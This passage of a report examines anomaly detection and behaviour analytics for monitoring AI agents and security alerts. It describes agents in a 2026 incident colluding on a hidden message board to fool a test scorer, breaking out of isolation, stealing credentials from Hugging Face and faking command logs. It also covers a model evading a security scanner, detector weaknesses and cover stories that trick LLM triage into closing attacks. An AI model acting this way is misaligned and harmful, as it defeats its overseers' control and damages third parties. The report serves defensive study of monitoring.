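The lower rate did not carry over to AgentDrift, where the Claude version wrongly flagged 31.3% of harmless runs. More than a quarter of these were deliberately difficult cases, which may explain part of the increase. An advertised false positive rate could therefore be badly wrong for a particular company, even with the same monitor and model.

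Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so its results there may slightly overstate its accuracy. It also calls a large language model for every step it checks, which makes it much more expensive to run than XGBoost.

### What 10,000 runs a day would mean

The next table applies the published false positive rates to an organisation with 10,000 harmless agent runs a day. For AegisUI, each "run" is one screen. The TraceAegis and TrajAD rates are instead calculated from their published precision and recall.

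| Detector and test | Target | Recall | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | Hijacks and errors | 96% | 330 |
| TraceAegis, procurement agent | Hijacks and errors | 93% | 600 |
| TrajAD, TrajBench | Errors and loops | 82% | About 1,700 |
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | Altered requests and responses | 93% | 710 |
| Random Forest, ATBench | Various attacks | 61% | 2,110 |
| Autoencoder, AegisUI | Malicious screens | 74% | 650 |
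| Random Forest, AegisUI | Malicious screens | 74% | 50 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 88% | 380 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDrift | Prompt injection | 87% | 3,130 |

If attackers also hijacked ten runs a day, AlignmentCheck would catch about nine of them at its AgentDojo rates, but only about one alert in 44 would be real. The same base-rate problem affects alerts about people's accounts. Abbasi and colleagues made a similar calculation for one of their own detectors, assuming that attackers had hijacked 2% of runs. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the detector would raise 12 false alarms for every true alert.

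If the SOC could investigate only ten false alarms a day, it would need a false positive rate of 0.1%. AUROC doesn't measure recall at that rate. Most of these tests are also too small to establish such a low rate. Researchers would need about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 0.1%. The AgentDojo test had 392 harmless runs, and the TraceAegis tests had about 300 each. Even the full-text detector that flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 harmless runs could have a true false positive rate of 0.4%.

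A company could combine an agent detector's score with other weak signals instead of sending every alert straight to an analyst. Combining weak signals removed most false alarms in Canale's simulation, but none of the agent studies tested this.

### How typical are these tests?

Most of the anomaly-detection studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues resemble TrajAD or AlignmentCheck more than TraceAegis. Six of the nine use language models to judge a trace in the context of its task or safety requirements, and about half can work while the agent is still running. Wang and colleagues also warn that shortening a long trace before judging it may discard the one step that matters.

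Attacks are also typically more common in tests of agent detectors than in real use. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of TraceAegis and TrajAD. In tests that mixed normal and abnormal runs, the abnormal share ranged from 16% to 86%. None of the evaluations varied this share to measure how detectors perform when attacks are rare, and six did not test on data from a different source.

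Only one of the eleven studies included attackers who adapt to the detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in AgentDrift, the sequence detector's recall fell from 68% to zero because the detector had learned to associate short tool responses with attacks. They did not check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent, so the result shows how fragile the detector is but not how often a real attack would succeed.

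The wider research on agent security has similar gaps. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences. Of the four aspects of quality they rated, real-world applicability had the lowest average score, 2.9 out of 5.

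The AlignmentCheck experiment is a useful independent test of released software, but not of a commercial UEBA product. It also left out LlamaFirewall's separate filter for incoming text and did not use Meta's default language model. Neither Zavrak nor Abbasi and colleagues tested the products that Exabeam and Securonix sell for monitoring agents. A buyer could learn more by red-teaming its own agents and counting false alarms over several weeks of ordinary runs.

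## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection by behaviour?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned the attack, so it tested both companies' monitoring under conditions that laboratory studies don't reproduce. Each company published an account of what it noticed and when.

### The warning signs at OpenAI

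The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it ran the test in environments meant to be isolated from the internet. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

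METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board improvised in an internal store of software packages. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

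The review did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the record of alerts is OpenAI's own.

| Dates | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another, then reached the internet | A team saw both, around 26 May | No response reported |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package store | An alert about a port sweep, on 27 June | Investigated, but let the test continue |
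| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | An alert on 5 July, then an unauthorised account | Rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | No alert reported | No response reported |
| 19 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

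The alert on 27 June was a good chance to prevent the attack. It was triggered by a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for available network services. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a likely one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

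The administrator access went unnoticed for nine days, until an outage led to its discovery. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A more sensitive detector would have helped only with the missed warnings.

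### How each company discovered the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which lasted about four and a half days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. OpenAI dates the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face's production systems to 04:38 on 11 July, less than two and a half days before the last action.

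Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The system revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals, as a combined risk score does, rather than through any single alert. The disclosure gives no time for the first alert, but the security team must have noticed something before it cut off access on 13 July.

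That may still have been slow for agents this fast. They went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Most of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts used to take longer.

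OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack while investigating an alert about agents' activity inside OpenAI. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert came two days later, and nobody yet had reason to connect it with Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

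According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. The two companies then realised, on 20 July, that they were probably investigating the same attack, about nine days after the first theft of production secrets. They made the connection by matching evidence from both organisations, and neither could have made it from a baseline of its own systems.

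The delay between an alert and a response also mattered. Less than three hours after the alert on 19 July, and before OpenAI began stopping the test, agents read 956 secrets from its cloud storage for credentials, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

### Would a baseline or a rule have worked sooner?

OpenAI doesn't describe a statistical baseline for its test agents. The alert on 19 July was about "unusual" requests, which suggests a comparison with normal activity, but a fixed rule could also have triggered it. The company has since promised a "common monitoring baseline" for its research systems, which means a minimum level of monitoring across them rather than a description of each agent's normal behaviour.

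A learned baseline would probably have worked badly here. Agents had been writing files to the package store since 20 April and leaving messages there since 12 May, so a baseline built from June's activity would have treated messages as normal. A new baseline could have been started when OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, but the new message board appeared less than three days later. With the 14-day learning period typical of Exabeam's rules, that baseline would have been ready on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

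The agents' activity did depart from their purpose, since they needed the store only to install software. This makes fixed rules more promising. Two would have been especially useful:

- **An alert for any new administrator account** that staff had not approved. Agents created two such accounts on 26 June, more than two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face.
- **An alert for any internet connection from a test that should have none.** After the rebuild, agents made their first successful connection just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the theft.

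To apply the internet rule, a detector would have had to know which task each request came from, because some other research tasks were allowed to use the internet and agents could send traffic through shared services.

Hugging Face had anomaly detection in place, and running an attacker's commands is a clear departure from the normal work of a machine that processes datasets. Elastic argues that its existing rules for such machines, which look for newly started command-line programs and download tools, still apply to attacks by agents. Elastic sells those rules and made the argument after details of the attack were public, so the argument doesn't establish that they would have worked better than Hugging Face's system. It does show that the attack's final behaviour was specific enough to describe in advance.

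### Two slower discoveries

Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to SBS News in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The delay was at least six weeks and possibly more than ten.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April. The announcement came three to four months later, though Anthropic may have discovered the breach well before then.

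These dates alone don't show which signal led to either discovery, or whether anyone had a baseline for the agents involved, but they do suggest something about what kind of detection could have worked.

An agent that browses the web routinely visits unfamiliar sites, so an alert for each first visit to a site would fire constantly. A site may also hold both public pages and private files. The site's operator knows which files are private and could set an alert for whenever an outsider opens one. That would be simpler than learning how every visiting agent normally behaves.

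In a hacking test, the agent's target is more informative than its technique. An agent can use the same commands to break into a practice machine or a real company, so a baseline of commands would treat both as ordinary. A list of permitted targets would distinguish them immediately, if the people running the test had written the list correctly and the software enforced it.

### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

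Many controls for agents examine one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for an internal model that could work on a problem for days. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted the results publicly.

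In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model continued with a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together defeated the scanner's purpose. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, or trajectory.

The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the actions and decides whether to continue. The monitor compares actions with what the agent is allowed to do, not with past behaviour as UEBA does, so it can work on an agent's first run and doesn't treat bad behaviour as acceptable because the agent has repeated it.

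To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It did not publish the number of cases, the recall or the false positive rate. The model may not have repeated its earlier actions in the replay, so the comparison is approximate.

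UEBA software with a conventional baseline might well have flagged one of the missed incidents. After a resource disappeared, the model began logging in to other machines under its user's account, and tried unsuccessfully to reach machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI considered this minor, but unfamiliar logins across several machines are a standard warning sign of an intruder.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Until then, its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on employees' coding agents rather than research work such as ExploitGym. OpenAI claims its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that a separate system for reviewing risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

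Both claims come from the company whose monitoring failed, and it made them after learning what to look for. Neither includes a count of false alarms. This matters because, according to METR, tens of thousands of agents were launched for the tests. At the 3.8% false positive rate AlignmentCheck had in its better test, a monitor would raise 760 false alarms over 20,000 harmless runs.

OpenAI's new response rules may matter as much as the monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders let the test continue because they didn't think they had enough reason to stop it.

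### When misbehaviour looks normal

Peer comparison could have produced opposite results during the July attack, depending on which agents were in the peer group. The attackers were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched, so they should have stood out in a group containing every test agent. But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. In a peer group drawn from those 533, an agent that refused to attack would have looked abnormal.

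The task an agent was working on would have been a better clue. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason. A detector could therefore have watched long runs on unsolved tasks more closely, before the agents did anything unusual.

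Shared credentials were another obstacle. Many of the agents used the same account for the package store, so the account's baseline would have mixed software installation with messages between agents. Even with a separate account for each agent, some of those messages could have looked authorised, because they required only the access that OpenAI had provided.

Agents can also corrupt the records that a baseline relies on. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that an agent had made one command appear in place of another. All the examples it noticed were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs or different logs. Either way, they are a reason to keep a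 separate record outside the agent's control.

The incidents were still not a severe test of whether monitoring can detect an agent that is trying to blend in. In the cases METR examined, the agents altered records to fool the automatic scorer rather than the people monitoring them, and many stated their plans openly in their written reasoning. A monitor that relies on such statements could miss an agent that doesn't make them.

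Just over two weeks before the attack, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety to examine how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. The paper treats anomaly detection as the practical way to combine different behavioural signs. The interviewees considered an agent's output the most reliable source of such signs, especially when the agent does far more than a task requires or uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. In hindsight, the attack fits both descriptions, since it involved breaking into a company for clues about a test score.

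Bollinger and colleagues had much less confidence in speed, and rate continuous activity at a pace no human could sustain as a weak sign because it is "easily mimicked". An agent can presumably hide its speed just as easily by adding pauses. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". That could catch agents like those in July, which made no effort to slow down, but it is weak protection against one that adds pauses.

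Bollinger and colleagues consider a legitimately deployed agent that exceeds its intended role a more immediate concern than one that escapes. Such an agent already has an account, permissions and a history of useful work, and it may give plausible reasons for actions that go further than its operators realise. If its role expands slowly, an adaptive baseline can expand with it, as it can when a thief changes behaviour gradually. The interviews can't show how often detection would fail in such cases, because the researchers had no confirmed incidents to test their proposals on.

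Decoys are a defence that doesn't rely on the agent's history. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. A tripwire might be a fake password that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use it triggers an alert, even if the agent's other activity looks ordinary. Tripwires won't detect an agent that misuses only the files and tools it needs for its job.

People's habits can also weaken detection. Bollinger and colleagues warn that operators review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. If the same operators also review alerts about the agent, each careless approval can add an unwanted action to the baseline. A company could check for this by having someone who doesn't work with the agent compare a sample of the approvals with the agent's original assignment.

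## Does behaviour analytics make operations more efficient?

Vendors and researchers claim that behaviour analytics saves security analysts' time, makes AI agents more reliable and cheaper to run, and gives IT and business managers useful data. The evidence is best for saving analysts' time, but most of it comes from simulations and is based on the number of alerts rather than the hours analysts spend.

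### How false alarms use up analysts' time

In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggests that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. The paper argues that too many alarms cause alert fatigue, in which people distrust their tools and eventually stop responding.

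The researchers surveyed 20 SOC workers and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Analysts also spent time adjusting tools, working out what normal activity looked like and filtering out noise, when they could have been looking for more sophisticated attacks.

The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from benign triggers, where the detector correctly finds something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a company may knowingly keep a vulnerable version of Java because an old system needs it. One interviewee said 99% of alarms were false positives, but the study attributes most of these to benign triggers, as Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* points out.

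Many of the harmless anomalies that UEBA flags are also benign triggers. If the payroll clerk logs in from Portugal while on holiday, the system correctly flags the country as new for her. A more precise baseline wouldn't prevent the alert, but access to the holiday calendar might.

The study is good evidence of how analysts experience alarms but not of how common the problem is, because senior staff helped choose the participants and five of the seven SOCs were in the UK. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem.

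More recent surveys by the security training organisation SANS, cited by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, suggest that the problem is widespread. In 2025, more than 60% of respondents encountered false positives frequently or very frequently. In a 2026 survey of 307 practitioners, 66% of false positives came from rules supplied by vendors. If that is right, many companies could reduce false alarms by fixing their existing rules before buying another product.

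### Ranking alerts by risk

Many SOCs try to reduce this work by giving alerts a risk score and reading the highest first. This approach, risk-based alerting, uses the same idea as UEBA's risk score but doesn't need a learned baseline for each user. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first systematic test of it in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

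They tested five ways to score an alert on eight datasets. The simplest used the severity that the rule's author had assigned. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking real alerts above false ones.

| What raises an alert's score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Several different rules fire on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| Many alerts concern the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
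| The rule's author gave it a high severity | 0.72 |
| The alert doesn't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| The type of alert has been rare over the past day | 0.48 |
| All five combined | 0.92 |

The researchers set the combined score's weights for each dataset using only the other seven, which makes the result more credible. In the dataset with the lowest share of real alerts, the top 10% of the ranking by combined score contained 43 of the 44 real alerts. The top 10% by severity would have contained about 29.

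This still leaves analysts with a lot of work. The top 10% of that dataset is about 919 alerts over less than four days, and 95% of them would be false. The workload was much more manageable on another dataset, where about 182 alerts over 27 days, or roughly seven a day, included 50 of the 51 real ones.

Rarity did no better than chance, which is surprising because UEBA relies heavily on unusual events. One reason is that some simulated attacks triggered the same rule thousands of times, so their alerts were common. The researchers also tested periods of a day at most, while Sentinel looks back up to 180 days for some features. The result is therefore weak evidence against first-time alerts in UEBA, but it supports combining different signals.

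The best results also require a delay, because the software scores each alert using alerts from both before and after it. With a one-hour window, the delay is 30 minutes. When the software could use only earlier alerts, the combined AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues call the delay manageable, but a SOC that needs to respond immediately would lose most of the advantage.

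Only one of the eight datasets contains ordinary activity from a real company, and the attack in it was simulated. The researchers assumed every alert takes the same time to investigate. They did not measure analysts' time or fatigue, and recommend studies with real analysts to measure both.

### Fewer alerts can still mean as much work

Security teams that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large improvements. According to Uetz and colleagues, the share of one team's alerts that were real rose from about 7% to 33%, another team cut its alerts by 80%, and a third claimed an 800-fold reduction. They call this evidence anecdotal and mention no control groups.

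Without a control group, a team can't tell whether the software caused the change. The team may also have fixed its worst detection rules, hired better analysts or faced fewer attacks in the same month. The share of alerts that are real can also rise because the new system flags less activity, which removes many false alarms but also misses some attacks.

Cutting the number of alerts can also save less time than the reduction suggests. Suppose a team handles 100 alerts a day at three minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. New software combines them into 20 larger alerts, but each takes 12 minutes because the analyst has to read several pieces of evidence. The team now has 80% fewer alerts but spends 240 minutes on them, only 20% less.

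*Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a controlled experiment in which 51 people each judged 50 alerts about impossible travel. The researchers randomly assigned each person a set with either 50% or 86% false alarms, and the median participant finished in under 16 minutes. A company could test a UEBA product the same way, by randomly giving some analysts its risk scores and others the ordinary alert list, then comparing their speed and the attacks they missed.

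### Letting a language model close alerts

A more ambitious way to save time is to have a language model read each alert and close the harmless ones before an analyst sees them. Canale tested this on alerts from the combined risk score in the simulated company.

The model received an alert, up to 25 of the underlying log entries, and background such as the employee's role, usual hours and on-call status. It classified the alert as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence level. A "benign" classification with at least 70% confidence closed the alert.

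The main test covered a day and a half, and the risk score detected 39 of the 73 attacks in that time. An attack can cause several alerts, so the table lists an attack as lost only if the model closed all of its alerts.

| Who reads the alerts first | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts only | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with stricter limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
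| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with tools to look up more evidence | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

With the basic setup, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but analysts would never have seen 31% to 44% of the attacks that the risk score had detected. That is a poor trade-off for most SOCs, and reporting only the share of false alarms removed would hide it.

The models misjudged real evidence rather than inventing log entries to justify their verdicts, and flash-lite gave the same answers when Canale repeated the test. Background information helped. Without the employee's role, hours and similar details, the share of all attacks still flagged after flash-lite's review fell from 30% to 21%.

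Attackers can also mislead the model through text they control, such as the name of their program or the reason they give for requesting emergency access. Plausible cover stories, such as "routine maintenance" or a made-up ticket number, worked better than direct instructions to classify an alert as benign, which rarely succeeded.

In one experiment, a second model wrote such cover stories, checked whether each one worked and tried again. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any cover story, and the second model got it to close 56% of the remaining 27 within eight attempts. It got Gemini 4 to close 17% of the attacks that Gemini 4 had not already closed.

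### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale got much better results by restricting the model's authority with a fixed policy:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 also goes to analysts, without the model reading it.
3. The model reads the remaining alerts, and can close one only if it is at least 90% confident.

Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of those 127 to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only the other 25 depended on the model. With Gemini 4, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and none of the 25 attacks was lost.

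The model mistakenly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This was partly because the system spread risk between linked accounts and machines, so one attack usually produced several alerts.

On three new simulated periods, false alarms again averaged 5.8 a day, but the model lost four attacks. This is consistent with the first result, because its 25 cases were too few to show that the risk of losing an attack was close to zero. If those cases were independent, the true loss rate could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

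The language model also kept more attacks when the detection feeding it was better, so a company can't count on the model to make up for poor detection. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it read alerts from the plain combined score, and 67% when the alerts came from a version with tuned rules and risk spreading, with the same 3.3 false alarms a day.

A smaller model that a company could run on its own hardware gave mixed results. After one round of training on labelled alerts, it missed 15 of the 25 attacks. After a second round it missed none, but analysts received 10.2 false alarms a day instead of 5.8. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts often made the model more likely to close attacks it had not seen in training. Such a model therefore needs to be tested again for missed attacks after each change.

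### What remains for the analyst

False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, a drop of 12. If each takes ten minutes to check, analysts save two hours a day. The ten minutes is an assumption, because Canale didn't measure how long people spent on an alert.

The saving looks smaller if a day's alerts about the same account or machine count as one case. Cases without any attack fell from 11.1 to 4.7 a day, but there were still about 91 cases a day in total. Most contained a real attack, because attacks are far more common in the simulation than in a real company.

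Some methods that find more attacks also create more cases. In another test, risk spreading produced 4.3 cases for each detected attack, compared with 1.2 for tuned rules. Analysts may then have to work out that four accounts and machines belong to one incident. The software could merge the cases automatically, but Canale didn't build that feature.

Alerts also don't contain everything an investigator needs. On average, the combined score's alerts included 46% of the log entries from the attack they detected, and the behaviour baselines' alerts included 39%. The analyst has to find the rest, and alert counts don't measure the time that takes.

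### Automatic containment

A system can also act on the model's verdict automatically, for example by disconnecting a laptop from the network. Canale compared this with having a person review every alert.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people each day | 76 | 6 |
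| Automatic actions each day | 0 | 16, of which 2 were mistaken |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast and required 92% fewer reviews, but it stopped about half as many attacks. Each method's median time covers only the attacks it contained, so part of the difference in speed may come from which attacks those were. The software simulated the analysts, drawing their delays from assumed working hours.

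A mistaken automatic action could disconnect an engineer who is repairing an urgent fault, which might cost the company more than an analyst's time would. Automatic action makes the most sense where the evidence is strong and staff can easily reverse the action.

### Describing an agent's work in four letters

For AI agents, efficiency means completing more tasks while using fewer tokens, since providers usually charge by the token. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, looks for patterns in agents' tool calls that go with failure and waste. The software reduces each run to a sequence of four letters, much as geneticists write DNA:

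- **X (explore)** means gathering information, such as reading a file or searching the web.
- **E (execute)** means changing something, such as writing a file or running a command.
- **P (plan)** means reasoning about the task or revising the approach.
- **V (verify)** means checking a result, for example by running a test or rereading a file the agent has just changed.

If an agent lists a folder, reads a file, writes a correction and then tests it, the sequence is X-X-E-V. Software assigns most of the letters based on the type of tool and the agent's recent actions, but the agent labels its own planning.

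The letters leave out the content of each action, so this method is suited to finding inefficient runs rather than hijacked ones.

Deng analysed 347 runs of the agent system DunCrew from eight days in March and April 2026, all using the same Alibaba model. The tasks included programming, web research and writing documents. Of the 42 runs in which the agent planned, explored and planned again (P-X-P), 83% succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all runs. This was the only three-letter pattern with a statistically significant link to failure. Deng examined all the two- and three-letter patterns, so one could have appeared significant by chance.

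Planning also made up about twice as large a share of the steps in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents may plan more on difficult tasks, so this doesn't show that planning causes failure.

### Warning an agent during a run

Deng then built software called Governor, which checks the sequence after every tool call. It uses rules based on earlier runs of the system. Three of them match when the agent:

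- explores twelve times in a row
- executes three times in a row without verifying anything
- switches between types of action in more than 60% of its steps

When a rule matches, Governor adds a short warning to the model's instructions for the next step. For instance, an agent that has explored too much gets an instruction to stop and try a different approach. Governor can't block a tool call, and the agent may ignore the warning. Each warning uses 50 to 100 tokens, and Governor doesn't need a second language model.

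Governor also tests its rules against new results and adjusts their limits. This is useful because a reasonable guess about wasteful behaviour can be wrong for a particular agent. One rule was meant to interrupt long runs, but runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, so Deng switched the rule off.

To evaluate Governor, Deng compared the days before and after its introduction.

| | Before, 27–30 March | After, 31 March–3 April |
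|---|---|---|
| Runs | 101 | 246 |
| Successful runs | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average tokens per run | 275,000 | 154,000 |
| Average steps per run | 22.2 | 14.0 |

Deng reports a 6.2% higher success rate, which means 6.2 percentage points, and 44% lower token use.

### Did the warnings cause the improvement?

The comparison can't establish that the warnings raised success or reduced token use. Deng acknowledges that nobody randomly assigned runs to use Governor and that the tasks may have changed. Two differences between the periods suggest that they did. The earlier period ran from Friday to Monday and the later one from Tuesday to Friday, and the number of runs rose from about 25 a day to more than 60. If people gave the agent easier or shorter tasks during the week, success would have risen and token use fallen even without warnings.

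The increase in success is also statistically weak. The percentages correspond to 12 failures before Governor and 14 after. A chi-square test, which measures how far a difference exceeds what chance would usually produce, gives about 3.1 with Governor's small-sample correction. That is below the 3.84 that Governor's own rules require for a difference to count as real.

The fall in token use is much larger, but some of the published numbers conflict. The average for all 347 runs is 8.7 steps in one table, but about 16.4 when calculated from the averages for the two periods. The rule against twelve explorations in a row reportedly fired in 146 runs, which would require at least 1,752 exploration steps, but Deng counts only 1,406 in the whole dataset. An earlier version of the rule required only eight explorations in a row, which might explain the second conflict.

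Of the runs that received a warning, 96.4% succeeded, compared with 86.8% of the later runs that didn't receive one. This difference is also poor evidence that the warnings helped. A run that fails in its first few steps ends before most rules can match, so the group that received warnings leaves out most of these early failures. Even the rule that Deng had switched off is listed with a 100% success rate.

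A fair test would switch Governor on for a random half of the runs of similar tasks. This would take little extra work, because the software already records each run's outcome and token use.

### Do the patterns apply to other agents?

Deng also analysed 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs. In successful runs, the agent verified its work after 54% of edits, compared with 28% in failed runs. The longest stretch of exploration averaged 4.8 steps in successful runs and 11.0 in failed ones.

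This supports the idea that sequences contain useful information about failure, but nobody gave these agents warnings, so it isn't a second test of Governor. The systems also differed. On DunCrew, runs with three explorations in a row succeeded slightly more often than average, and long runs did very well, whereas on SWE-agent, failed runs were almost twice as long as successful ones, so a limit that saves money on one system could interrupt useful work on the other.

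TrajAD also looks for loops and pointless detours, but it was tested on recorded runs, so the results can't show how many tokens a company would save by stopping an agent when the detector raises an alarm. At its implied false positive rate of about 17%, automatic stops could waste a good deal of finished work.

Companies can use records of agents' behaviour to save money even without intervening while the agents run. On DunCrew, 77% of the agent's searches of its own memory returned nothing, and Deng estimates that these failed searches used 11% of the tokens in tasks that involved memory. An engineer could fix the search or have the agent use it less often. Companies can also use the records to compare how many actions different models need for the same work, though a model that takes fewer actions doesn't always cost less.

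### Licences, faults and capacity

The same records could help people outside security. For example, behaviour records revealed the DunCrew memory-search fault. Security alerts can also point to ordinary IT problems. Uetz and colleagues note that a harmless misconfiguration may set off one rule many times, and the vulnerable version of Java in Alahmadi and colleagues' example needs replacing.

Behaviour analytics could plausibly save money by identifying unused licences, but this is an inference rather than a measured result. Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 licences, and 120 of the employees who hold them have not opened the program for 90 days. Cancelling those 120 licences would save $3,600 a month. But some of those employees may be on leave, and others may need the program only for the annual accounts. An AI agent working through an employee's account could also make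 a licence appear active when the employee doesn't use it.

A company doesn't need UEBA for this, because a list of last logins provides the same information. Behaviour analytics might help if it can separate the person's activity from the agent's, or find a group of employees who have switched to another program. None of the studies discussed here measured savings from such uses. Managers might also use the records to judge individual employees, which raises separate legal questions.

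Behaviour analytics is similarly limited for capacity planning. An hourly baseline can help IT staff see when backups will slow the network, and a sudden departure from it may reveal a fault. But a disk that fills by the same amount every day shows no anomaly until it is full. IT staff need a forecast of when that will happen, which anomaly detection doesn't provide.

Security and IT teams may not need the same logs. When Canale removed the simulated company's performance measurements and records of calls between services, which made up 14% of all log entries, detection didn't measurably change. However, a count of calls between services helped in a separate test with many unusual calls. Engineers use both kinds of record to find faults and plan capacity, so a company that keeps them mainly for IT should count their cost as an IT cost.

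### What it costs to run

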